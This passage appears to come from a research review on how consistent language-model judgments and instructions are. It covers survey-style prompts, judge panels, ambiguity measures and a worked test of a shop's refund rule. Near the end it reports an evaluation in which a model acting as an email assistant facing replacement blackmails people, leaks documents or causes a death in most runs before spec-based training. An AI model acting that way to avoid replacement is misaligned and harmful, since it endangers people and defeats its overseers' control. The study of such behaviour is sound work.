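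Fewer options also produce more agreement by chance. Two runs that choose at random agree half the time with two options, a fifth of the time with five, and about 1% of the time with the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) used it to measure agreement across three identical runs of open models that judged other models' writing. When the models only had to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Even with two options, none reached the usual standard of 0.8.

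Switching off random sampling made these judges' runs agree, but their accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an average sampled run. The majority verdict of three sampled runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single sampled run, so the variation between runs contained some useful information.

The range of a numerical scale seems to matter less than the task. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.85 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.84 on 0 to 100 and 0.81 on 0 to 10. The ranking of the scales differed for some tasks, so these figures don't establish a best scale for every purpose.

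The differences between tasks were much larger. When the raters scored summaries from 0 to 5, the human panel's average had a reliability of 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the model panel's. The human panel was twice as large, which makes its average more reliable, but a panel of twelve similar models would still reach only about 0.73.

Limiting answers to round numbers can also make them appear to agree. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a model's answers bunched around a few values when it had to choose from multiples of 10 between 0 and 100, but spread out when it could choose any number in that range. The model underestimated the average human answer in both cases.

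### Reversed scales, numbers and words

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had four ordered answers, for example from "very important" to "not at all important". The researchers reversed the order of the answers and, separately, asked for the number of an answer instead of its words. Both changes significantly affected the answers of all five models, even though they left the meaning the same.

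On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of layout for a cultural difference. The size of the shifts is uncertain because the published formula multiplies each average by its condition's share of the data before subtracting. If the two conditions were equally large, this would halve the real difference. The team ran the models at temperature zero and averaged three runs, so the study measures the effect of presentation rather than run-to-run variance.

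Researchers disagree about what remains after correcting for such effects. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which adjusting for the order and labels of options made models' survey answers more evenly spread, so much of the apparent opinion may have been a preference for certain positions. *GYROval* (2026) also cites this work, but adds a study in which models showed stronger cultural tendencies when they could answer freely.

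The method used to extract a model's answer affects how much the answer changes when the response options are presented differently. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight such methods by having ten open models predict people's political attitudes. They reversed the order of the options and switched between letters and full text, then measured agreement across these versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The figures below are for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters.

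| Method | Agreement across versions |
|---|---|
| Take the most probable first token | 0.27 |
| Allow only the listed answers, in JSON | 0.74 |
| The same, with written reasoning first | 0.69 |
| Let the model answer freely, then have it classify its own answer | 0.76 |

JSON worked about as well as free text here, although it conflicts with many other formatting rules. Having the models reason before answering did not help. The smallest models scored no higher than 0.34 with any method, which suggests that a well-chosen answer form can't make up for a weak model.

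Consistent answers across versions of an instruction are weak evidence of how a model will act. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that the values models expressed in surveys only weakly matched the actions they favored in everyday scenarios, such as deciding whether to take in elderly parents.

### Factual questions and opinions

If models change their answers to factual questions as often as their answers to opinion questions, the cause is probably general sensitivity to prompts. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (July 2026) with three sets of factual questions and three sets about politics and values. They gave four families of models several versions of each question at temperature zero, and measured consistency as the share of versions that received the most common answer.

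| What changed | Factual | Opinion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Spacing, capitals and layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels, such as A or 1 | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |
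| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.062 |

The first row may be misleading. A model that can answer a factual question correctly should do so wherever the right option appears, so 0.485 is suspiciously low. Kamal and colleagues describe converting relabeled answers back to their original meaning, but they don't mention doing this for reordered ones. If they compared only the letters, a model that always chose "agree" would have appeared to change its answer whenever "agree" moved from A to D.

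Without that row, average consistency is 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinions. General prompt noise then lowers consistency by about 9 percentage points, and asking for opinions lowers it by about 5 more. The four changes of wording add only about 2 points on average, so most of the extra instability comes from how the question and its options appear on the page. Some of it may also come from the measure, which treats a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a complete change of answer.

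### Forced choices and room for "it depends"

A question without a neutral option can lead a model to express a preference it would not otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues later asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using two scales. Its answers implied a ranking of the countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale included that option.

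The ranking is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference, but the neutral answers do not prove that the model has no bias. Training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal when it can, while some bias still affects its choice when it must pick. Both forms of answer produce a clear pattern, but neither pattern alone shows how the model would treat people from these countries in other tasks.

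Limiting the length of an answer has less predictable effects. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name things such as a tree, first in one word and then without a limit. Oak made up 94% of the one-word answers and 95% of the free ones, so the limit did not cause the agreement. But the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh when the limit was removed, probably because van Gogh's name is usually written as more than one word. In a simulated shopping task, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that a one-word limit changed how often a model chose Pampers at a given price, over 1,000 runs per price.

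In the shop, the option to transfer a customer to a person lets the assistant answer "it depends". Without that option, the assistant must grant or refuse refunds that the owner would want to decide himself. Adding it could make the remaining decisions more consistent simply by removing the hardest cases. The owner would need to count transfers as well as disagreements, because an assistant that transferred every customer would produce no disagreements.

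### Required steps before the answer

An instruction can require the model to work through set steps before it decides. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested an answer format with separate fields for facts, heuristics (inferences and assumptions) and emotion (signals of feeling or priority). After filling these in, the model chose an action and gave a reason. The tasks were eight dilemmas from student life, written in Korean, with no correct answers.

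Any form might make answers look more alike, so the researchers added three sham forms with irrelevant fields. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times under every condition. A program turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how close the responses were to their average, with a maximum score of 1.

| Required fields | Similarity of responses |
|---|---|
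| None | 0.952 |
| Color, animal, weather, food, mood | 0.962 |
| Time, place, participant, activity, object | 0.962 |
| Meaningless symbols | 0.962 |
| Fact, heuristic, emotion | 0.974 |

About 45% of the gain in similarity came from filling in any form at all. The scores include the field names, which raise similarity because they are identical in every response. In a related test, removing the names eliminated the gain from JSON alone but not the gain from separating facts, heuristics and emotion. That separation therefore seems to make the remaining text more similar.

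The form did not make the chosen action more consistent. In an earlier round with 19 models, the action consistency score was 0.69 with free answers and 0.65 with the form. For the newer models, Lee and Park report a decision reversal rate of 7% with the form and 8% without it. In the runs behind the 7%, however, the model received its own earlier answer, including the action it had chosen, while their notes describe the 8% runs as single-turn. When models used the form without seeing an earlier answer, the rate was 39%. One of the researchers has applied for patents on the method. The paper does not claim that the method improves the quality of decisions.

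Checking each rule in turn seems more likely to help when an instruction contains many rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge whether 500 conversations broke any of 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's model specification. The models saw either the whole list or one rule at a time. They were called inconsistent when their verdict on the whole list differed from the strictest of their 57 separate verdicts. For example, when Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only the rule on regulated advice, it decided that advice about melatonin for a ten-year-old broke it, but it found no violation when it saw the whole list.

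The researchers then required a JSON verdict on every rule before the overall verdict. This reduced inconsistency in three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and increased it in two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. The overall verdict now almost always matched the judge's own checklist, but the checklist entries still differed from the verdicts the judge gave when it judged each rule separately. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, seeing the whole list significantly changed the verdict, almost always making it more lenient.

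The separate judgments may be wrong. If each separate check has an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm in 68% of harmless conversations. This may help explain why inconsistency rose from 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. These inconsistency figures compare two ways of asking, averaged over five runs, so they do not measure variance between runs.

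Fields can also influence each other when a model fills in several at once. When Camuffo and colleagues asked for scores from 0 to 100 on ten aspects of a new business, changing the order of the fields moved GPT-4o mini's scores for the founding team by about 12 points. Narrow questions made contract review more stable, but in that case a logic program combined the answers.

### Steady predictions of people's answers

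A model's answers can be nearly identical in every run and still badly misrepresent the people it is imitating. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (November 2026) gave three models six facts about each of 340 Americans, such as age, education and party. The models predicted how much each person agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale, and how much confidence the person had in federal oversight of vaccine safety, on a three-point scale. Alpha measures agreement across ten runs at a temperature of 0.2. Distance is how many scale points the predictions would have to move, on average, to match the real distribution of answers.

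| Model | Alpha, vaccine safety | Distance, vaccine safety | Alpha, oversight | Distance, oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Claude's predictions hardly varied between runs, but it predicted that 34% of the people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

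Huang and Lee also kept the answer options the same but changed the prompt, by moving party to a different place in the profile or rewriting a casual description as a formal record. Agreement with individual people's answers rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only seven of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Averaged over the positions of party in the profile, the formal record raised Claude's agreement on oversight by 0.046 but moved its predictions 0.036 points further from the real distribution.

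The measure of agreement, quadratic-weighted kappa, allows this to happen. It can be written as

κ = 1 − E / C

where E is the average squared error and C is the error expected if the same predictions were paired with people at random. More spread-out predictions raise C. If E grows from 0.60 to 0.62 while C grows from 1.00 to 1.10, kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.44 even though the errors are larger. Claude's squared error did grow in this comparison, so its higher kappa came from the spread and average of its predictions. Such conflicts were rare. Of the 17 clear changes in distance across all models, 15 were improvements, and both exceptions involved Claude and the question about oversight.

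### Where models and people differ

Models seem to use neutral options differently from people. In the vaccine survey, 26% of people neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, but the models predicted this answer for only 0% to 5%. For confidence in oversight, however, the models placed 56% to 86% of people in the middle category, compared with 38% in reality. Huang and Lee cite an earlier survey study in which most people who chose "neither agree nor disagree" had no opinion. The models may be inferring a position from each profile even when the person has none.

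When a survey lets people avoid giving a substantive answer, as with Krosnick and Berent's "don't know" option, only some do so, whereas GPT-4o switched to "no preference" in every comparison. The two options differ in meaning, but the contrast suggests that the effect of adding an option to a model's instructions should be tested separately.

Models also differ from survey respondents, who tend to say yes whatever the statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models in three languages and found a tendency to say no in English. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), newer models can lean strongly toward yes or no, depending on the model. A correction designed for people could therefore make a model's answers worse.

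The findings on labels are harder to compare. Survey evidence is mixed on whether verbal labels make people's answers more consistent. The shift Khan and colleagues found between numbers and words can occur without any change in how much a model's answers vary between runs. Testing whether labels make a model's answers more consistent would require running the same questions repeatedly, with and without labels.

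## Predicting and testing the stability of a draft instruction

Before customers depend on a new refund rule, the shop's owner wants to know whether it will produce consistent decisions. The easiest check is to read the rule, or to have an expert or a language model read it. Survey researchers have long relied on similar checks, because measuring reliability directly means interviewing the same people more than once.

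### How well survey pretests predict reliability

In an expert review, specialists in questionnaire design look for flaws in a draft question. In a cognitive interview, a volunteer thinks aloud while answering, and the interviewer notes any difficulty. Automated tools include the Survey Quality Predictor and the Question Understanding Aid (QUAID), which flags linguistic features that may cause problems.

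These methods often disagree. *Evaluating Survey Questions* (Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, 2012) compared several of them on 15 questions, in five sets of three, each on one subject. Four experts rated the questions, 45 volunteers took part in cognitive interviews, and more than 5,000 people answered online. The study estimated each question's validity from how closely its online answers tracked the answers to a related question. In the table, a positive correlation means that questions that did well under one method tended to do well under the other.

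| Methods compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Cognitive interviews and estimated validity | 0.72 |
| Cognitive interviews and Survey Quality Predictor | 0.07 |
| Expert review and estimated validity | −0.23 |
| Expert review and cognitive interviews | −0.41 |
| Expert review and Survey Quality Predictor | −0.61 |

With so few questions, only the first and last figures are statistically significant. The experts also disagreed with one another, with a median correlation of 0.36 between their ratings. The correlations between cognitive interviewers were only 0.14 to 0.33.

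The researchers, themselves specialists, had deliberately made two of the questions worse. In one, they replaced "willing to help their neighbors" with the vaguer "willing to help other people". Cognitive interviews singled out this question, but no method singled out the other. Neither change clearly made answers less stable. When people answered again about five weeks later, the correlation between their two answers was 0.55 for the vaguer question, compared with 0.45 and 0.57 for the other two in its set.

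Maitland tried to predict the reliability of 53 survey questions that people answered twice, two weeks apart (*A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions*, a conference talk). The best prediction drew on five methods, using, for example, memory problems found in cognitive interviews and, for subjective questions, the Survey Quality Predictor's score. With many possible predictors and only 53 questions, some of these may have been selected by chance.

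Maitland also examined questions whose answers researchers had checked against official records. Expert review alone explained 36% of the differences in accuracy between questions, cognitive interviews alone explained 7%, and the two together explained 41%. In Yan and colleagues' study, however, cognitive interviews had tracked validity and expert review had not, so which method to trust is unsettled. *How do question evaluation methods compare in predicting problems* looked at signs of trouble such as missing or slow answers and found partial support for combining methods.

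The later *Comparing Methods for Assessing Reliability* (2020) was less encouraging. It used a national sample of Americans who answered questions about tobacco and health twice, about two weeks apart. The results of QUAID and another method of judging questions in advance were at best weakly related to the reliability of the answers. QUAID did help predict which questions adults skipped or answered slowly.

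Yan and colleagues concluded that there seems to be no easy substitute for measuring reliability and validity. The lack of one matters less for language models, which are much easier to retest than people.

### Predicting disputes from the text of a rule

Prediction markets offer a large collection of written rules with known results. People on these sites bet on future events, and each bet has a contract that explains how the site will decide the outcome. Some contracts lead to disputes. For example, people bet on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025, then disagreed about whether his dark jacket and trousers counted.

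In Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026), Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal describe a tool that predicts such disputes. They had GPT-4.1 score 10,000 contracts on ten possible flaws, from 0 (no concern) to 3 (severe ambiguity). They trained a statistical model on these scores and on which contracts were disputed. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the model picked the disputed one about three times in four. The most useful warning signs were a vaguely defined question, an unclear entity and no named source for settling the outcome.

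Asking a model directly for a prediction worked much less well. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, showed four models 12 example contracts and asked which of 1,098 others would lead to a dispute. Half of the 1,098 did, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, while GPT-4o was right only 40%. The Free Systems tool would be right about 68% of the time on an evenly split set if its scores follow bell-shaped distributions.

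Wen and colleagues infer that the clarity of the wording is not decisive in disputes, but their models may only have failed to find the relevant signs without training on real disputes. The Free Systems result does not prove that unclear wording causes disputes either. Hall and Paschal point out that events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for, and that GPT-4.1 may have known about some famous disputes.

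A model's decisions can also be stable on questions that people dispute. Wen and colleagues had models with web access settle 259 disputed contracts three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 96% of them, compared with 64% for GPT-4o. A rule that customers would argue over may therefore get consistent decisions from one assistant but not from another.

### Measuring ambiguity through cases

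How vague or exact a rule sounds is not a reliable guide to whether readers will agree on what it requires. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines ambiguity as disagreement about how a rule applies to particular cases. Its measure, DELTA, has three steps.

The first step is to collect realistic cases that are likely to cause problems. People or a language model can write them. In the automated version, GPT-5 takes two competing policies and tries to generate cases that comply with one but violate the other.

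Next, a varied group of raters applies the policy to every case. In the automated version, GPT-5 invents opposed pairs of people, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Gemini 2.5 Flash plays each person, first writing a short paragraph about that person's values and concerns. Each rater answers two questions, whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. If q is 1 for "permits" and q′ is 1 for "prohibits", and each is otherwise 0, the rater's judgment is

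x = (q + 1 − q′) / 2

A rater who thinks that the policy neither permits nor prohibits the case gets 0.5.

The last step is to score the disagreement. For each case, let x̄ be the average judgment. The score is

d = 4 · x̄ · (1 − x̄)

The value d is 0 when all raters give the same definite answer and 1 when they are evenly split. A policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all cases.

Suppose ten raters apply "Grant refunds requested within a reasonable time" to the 45-day kettle. Four say the rule permits a refund, four say it prohibits one, and two say it does neither. The average judgment is 0.5, so d is 1. Of this, 0.2 comes from the two raters who could not reach a definite answer and 0.8 from differences between raters. If everyone agrees about requests after 10 and 90 days, the score over the three cases is 0.33. A set with more borderline cases would give the same rule a higher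 score, so scores are comparable only between policies tested on the same cases with the same raters.

To check the automated version against people, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from a version of the legal test for incitement to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." Thirty American adults applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies. The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 produced a much weaker correlation. Asking it to imagine cases and estimate how much people would disagree also worked poorly, so the model apparently has to work through actual cases.

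The correlation of 0.48 is only moderate and comes from one subject. With 20 policies, a standard approximation puts the true value between about 0.05 and 0.76.

A second test used policies that Dong and colleagues designed to mislead a reader. Ten sounded vague but produced agreement, and ten sounded concrete but depended on a contested idea. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous, while the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. This shows that direct ratings can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often they fail, because the researchers designed the policies to expose that weakness. The raters in this test were also simulated.

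DELTA measures disagreement between different readers, whereas the shop's customers all deal with one assistant. The owner can adapt it by replacing the raters with repeated runs of that assistant. If p is the share of runs that grant the refund, the score becomes 4p(1 − p), which is the variance across runs divided by its maximum. The search for difficult cases is the part of the method worth keeping. In Dong and colleagues' data, ten cases and ten raters were enough to rank policies in nearly the same order as the full set, with an average correlation of 0.87.

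### Models' judgments of their own rules

An owner might also ask the model which rules it can apply consistently, or more specifically, which rules a fixed check can settle and which require judgment. A few lines of code can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". This distinction matters for stability because narrow questions made contract review much more stable.

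Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, had Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 label 832 conditions as checkable or as requiring judgment. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases. On conditions from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance, agreement between pairs of models fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The direction of the errors varied by model and by set of rules. GPT-4o was the most cautious model on the regulations, where it wrongly called checkable only 1% of the conditions that required judgment. On rules for an AI agent that handles credit, it was the least cautious, at 71%. That figure is based on only 24 conditions, but all four models made this error more often on these rules than on the regulations. Rhodes suggests that such rules look mechanical because they mention data fields like "customer_consent_logged".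 If the agent itself fills in that field, checking it shows only that the agent claims to have obtained consent.

Changing the text around a condition can expose instability that repeating identical text misses. When given identical text months later, three of the models reproduced 97% to 99% of their own labels. But neutral changes to the surrounding text made Opus contradict itself on 33% of the conditions that the models disagreed on, and GPT-4o on 44%, compared with 5% and 7% of undisputed conditions. Sonnet and Llama showed no clear effect of this kind, although Sonnet was sensitive to paraphrases. The comparison with reruns is imperfect because the rerun figures include easy conditions and because a single changed label among several rewordings counted as a contradiction.

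Rhodes describes the opposing labels as confident, but the prompt did not allow the models to hedge, so the confidence may reflect the answer format as much as the models' assessment. A language model also supplied the correct labels for the regulations. When a person labeled 53 financial rules instead, agreement between the models was still only 0.34 to 0.48.

More detailed directions made the models agree more often but did not make their labels reliable. Adding a decision procedure and eight worked examples reduced the share of disputed conditions in the AI Act from 65% to 34%. Across both sets of regulations, the models newly agreed on 71 conditions, but only 58% of those shared labels were correct. Labeling all 71 "checkable" would have been correct 75% of the time. With eight different but equally correct examples, 76% of the newly shared labels were correct. The examples in a rubric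 can therefore affect the result as much as the rule under review.

A model's comments on a draft are still useful as suggestions. If one comment is that "broken" is unclear, the owner can write a test case about a cracked lid and see how the assistant handles it.

### Testing a draft by running it

To test a draft, the owner writes a set of cases and decides the right outcome for each. He then writes several wordings of the draft that he considers equivalent and runs every wording on every case several times. This crossed design lets him estimate how much of the variance comes from the cases, the wordings and the runs.

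The pattern of errors suggests what to revise. If the assistant decides the same case differently from run to run under every wording, the rule probably doesn't settle that case. If the result depends on the wording, the cause may be the order of clauses, the layout or an unintended change of meaning. If every run gives the same wrong answer, the draft may lack a requirement that the owner considered obvious.

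After revising the draft, the owner needs to test it on new cases. A new sentence about scratched kettles will probably fix the instability in the first test's scratched kettle case, but it may not help with a dented toaster. Reusing the old cases also exaggerates progress, because some of them looked unstable partly by chance and would tend to look more stable in a second test even if the draft had not changed.

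### Comparing two drafts

Ordinary statistical tests can find a difference between two drafts that mean the same thing. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) showed this with simulated market research. Ten models played shoppers of different ages, occupations and incomes, and said whether they were interested in a product. The study divided 50 ways of saying "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" into two groups. Since both groups described the same product, a valid test at the usual 5% threshold should find a difference in at most about 5% of trials.

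The sign test, a standard method, counts how many shoppers prefer each version to determine whether the split is too uneven to be due to chance. With 50 shoppers, it wrongly found a difference in roughly 50% to 70% of trials for most models. With 10 shoppers, the error rate was mostly between 20% and 30%.

The sign test assumes that each shopper provides independent evidence. But if one group of wordings happens to include a phrase that makes the model more likely to say yes, most shoppers shift in the same direction. The test then treats one accident of wording as 50 independent results. Adding shoppers makes the error worse because it adds results without adding wordings.

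Helm and Priebe's alternative treats the wording as the unit of evidence. For an instruction, test cases can take the place of shoppers. The procedure is then:

1. Pair each wording of draft A with a wording of draft B.
2. For each pair j, average the results over all cases and runs, and calculate the difference dⱼ between the drafts.
3. Average these differences to get T.
4. Randomly reverse the signs of the differences many times, and recalculate the average each time.
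5. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as T.

If the drafts are equivalent, swapping the labels A and B within a pair should make no difference, so T should be typical of the values produced by the random reversals. With 50 shoppers and five wordings, this test wrongly found a difference in at most 7% of trials for any model.

The number of wordings limits what the test can detect. Five pairs allow only 2⁵, or 32, combinations of signs. Even if all five favor the same draft, the exact p-value is 2/32, or 6.3%, which is above the 5% threshold. With six pairs, the p-value can be as low as 2/64, or 3.1%.

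When the total number of runs is fixed, testing more wordings is also better than running each wording more times. With 50 shoppers, Helm and Priebe compared 5 wordings at 20 runs each with 20 wordings at 5 runs each. Using 20 wordings raised the chance of detecting a real difference between sneakers and boots from 16% to 67% for one Mistral model and from 49% to 100% for a larger one. Part of this gain probably comes from the limit on five pairs.

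Pairing wordings carefully can also help. In the formal model behind the test, both wordings in a pair have the same accidental effect, which would cancel out in the comparison. In the sneaker experiment, the two groups had separate wordings, so the effects did not cancel. An owner can remove some of these accidental effects by comparing two bulleted lists, then two single paragraphs.

An owner who will never edit the chosen text can skip this test and compare the two exact texts over many cases. The test can also compare steadiness instead of accuracy if step 2 uses the share of runs that agree, but the owner should then check the success rates too.

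### One cycle with the refund rule

All the numbers in this example are invented. The owner starts with the rewritten refund rule, which sets a limit of 30 days from delivery, lets customers try an item, and transfers unsettled requests to a person. He writes six wordings, with the transfer rule at the start of the first three and at the end of the others. He tests each wording five times on each of ten requests, for a total of 300 runs.

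| Request | Right decision | Correct runs out of 5, by wording | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven routine requests | Varies | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 30 of 30 each |
| Kettle with a small scratch | Refund | 4, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3 | 15 of 30 |
| Toaster with no recorded delivery date | Transfer | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 15 of 30 |
| Kettle used every morning for three weeks | Refuse | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 30 |

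The assistant is right in 80% of runs, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The scratched kettle's counts differ between wordings about as much as chance would produce if every wording had a 50% success rate. On that assumption, 0.11 of the variance comes from the cases, 0.025 from the wordings and 0.025 from the runs.

The scratched kettle and the toaster have the same total but need different repairs. The rule does not mention scratches, so the owner adds a sentence about them. For the toaster, he moves the transfer rule to the start. The kettle used every morning shows no instability at all, but the assistant always refunds it because the draft never defines "try". The owner revises the rule:

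> If the order record has no delivery date, or the rules below do not settle the request, transfer the customer to a person. Refund the full price if the customer asks no more than 30 days after delivery and has used the item no more than five times. Small scratches do not matter. Do not refund an item that the customer has broken or used more than five times.

He then writes ten fresh requests and compares the new draft with the original, which had the transfer rule at the end. He uses six pairs of wordings, and the two drafts in each pair share a layout and style. Each percentage below is based on 50 runs.

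| Pair | Original draft | New draft | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 92% | 14 |
| 2 | 82% | 90% | 8 |
| 3 | 84% | 94% | 10 |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 16 |
| 5 | 80% | 82% | 2 |
| 6 | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| Average | 80% | 90% | 10 |

Only two of the 64 possible combinations of signs, all plus and all minus, give an average at least 10 points from zero, so the p-value is 3.1%. If the fifth pair had favored the original draft by 2 points, the p-value would have been 6.3%, so the evidence for the new draft is not overwhelming. The test also treats the ten requests as fixed. A different ten might show a smaller improvement, and a real test should include many more.

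Under the new draft, the assistant made 30 errors, 26 of them on one request. A customer wanted to return a blender after a week but did not say how often she had used it. The owner would have given her a refund, and under the original draft the assistant always did. Under the new draft, it usually transferred her to a person, because with the limit of five uses, the rules no longer determined whether she should get a refund. The owner could tell the assistant to ask customers how often they have used an item, but would then need another set of fresh requests to test that instruction.

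## What this means for specifying model conduct

The model that receives the shop owner's refund rule has already learned a great deal about how to behave. Its developer describes how the model should behave in a model specification, sometimes called a constitution, and uses that document in training.

Training on a specification changes the model's parameters, so it affects every conversation, even when the specification isn't in the prompt. A system prompt doesn't change the parameters. It changes token scores only in conversations that include it. The owner can replace a system prompt in minutes, but changing what the model has learned requires more training.

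### From a document to a trained model

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A model answers potentially harmful requests. A copy of it criticizes each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, the developer trains a new model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a randomly chosen principle, and training rewards answers like the ones it picks.

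Each of these judgments depends on how a model interprets the principle. If it applies "minimize harm" only to physical injury in one case but also to hurt feelings in the next, training rewards inconsistent conduct. An ambiguous specification can therefore make a model's behavior less stable before anyone writes a system prompt.

Developers also use specifications to generate training material. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says it does this with the constitution it published in January 2026. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such process. The researchers had a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters read sections of a specification and write pairs of dilemmas. The two dilemmas in a pair differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorized an action. The model then answered them with the specification in view, and the researchers trained it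 on its best answers with the specification removed.

The researchers tested the trained model as an email assistant that faces replacement and can blackmail people, leak documents or cause a death. The average rate of such actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%, although the training used only single exchanges and the test involved longer tasks. When they switched off the model's reasoning, the rate rose to 38.4%. A written specification can change conduct in situations it doesn't mention, but the effect may depend on whether the model's reasoning is on.

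OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its current models. It gives several reasons why the models depart from the specification. Training may lag behind changes to the text or teach something unintended, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new circumstances. Better wording would not remove any of these causes.

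### What system prompts contain

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analyzed 407 system prompts from 62 companies. Anthropic had published 31 of them, and the rest were leaks or reconstructions of uncertain accuracy. A simple program that sorted passages by their vocabulary assigned 58% of the words to tools and procedures, 12% to formatting and style, and 5% to safety. These shares are rough, because the program sorted only 35 of 48 sample passages correctly.

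Many of the prompts have features that could make behavior unstable. One check found requests for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 prompts. Another found that 116 prompts both ban lists and require lists, tables or similar formatting, and that 85 include instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These instructions need not conflict, since they may apply to different situations. A separate automated tool flagged vague quantifiers in 87% of the prompts.

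System prompts also change often. Successive releases of Anthropic's official prompts for its Sonnet models differed by an average of 1,319 words, counting additions and deletions. Five recent official prompts averaged about 3,080 words, so a typical revision is substantial. Leaked versions of the same five averaged 20,215 words, most of them about tools. If the leaks are accurate, the published prompts contain only a small part of what the model receives.

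The corpus study examined texts and did not test behavior. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews evidence on behavior from 287 papers published from 2022 to 2025. Some papers report that ranking instructions by source helps keep conduct consistent, even across subjects and in long conversations. Others report that models sometimes follow the lower-ranked instruction, drift over several turns, or behave differently when the rules are reordered. The review sorts claims by type without combining the results into an estimate, so it shows that researchers disagree but not how stable system prompts are on average. The papers also cover several generations of models.

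Governments have begun to treat system prompts as evidence of how models behave. Under an American executive order of July 2025, a company selling language models to federal agencies may disclose its system prompt to help show that a model is ideologically neutral. Guidance issued that December does not clearly require anyone to test what the prompt does. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI gives evaluators the system prompt along with the rest of the specification, but does not require a new evaluation when the prompt changes. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control". Disclosure still shows what a company asked the model to do, which helps outsiders decide what to test.

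### Setting principles against each other

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations that a specification fails to settle. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models wrote requests that would force an answer to trade one value off against the other. They also wrote two versions of each request from a user who already leaned toward one side. In one example, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut costs by 50%.

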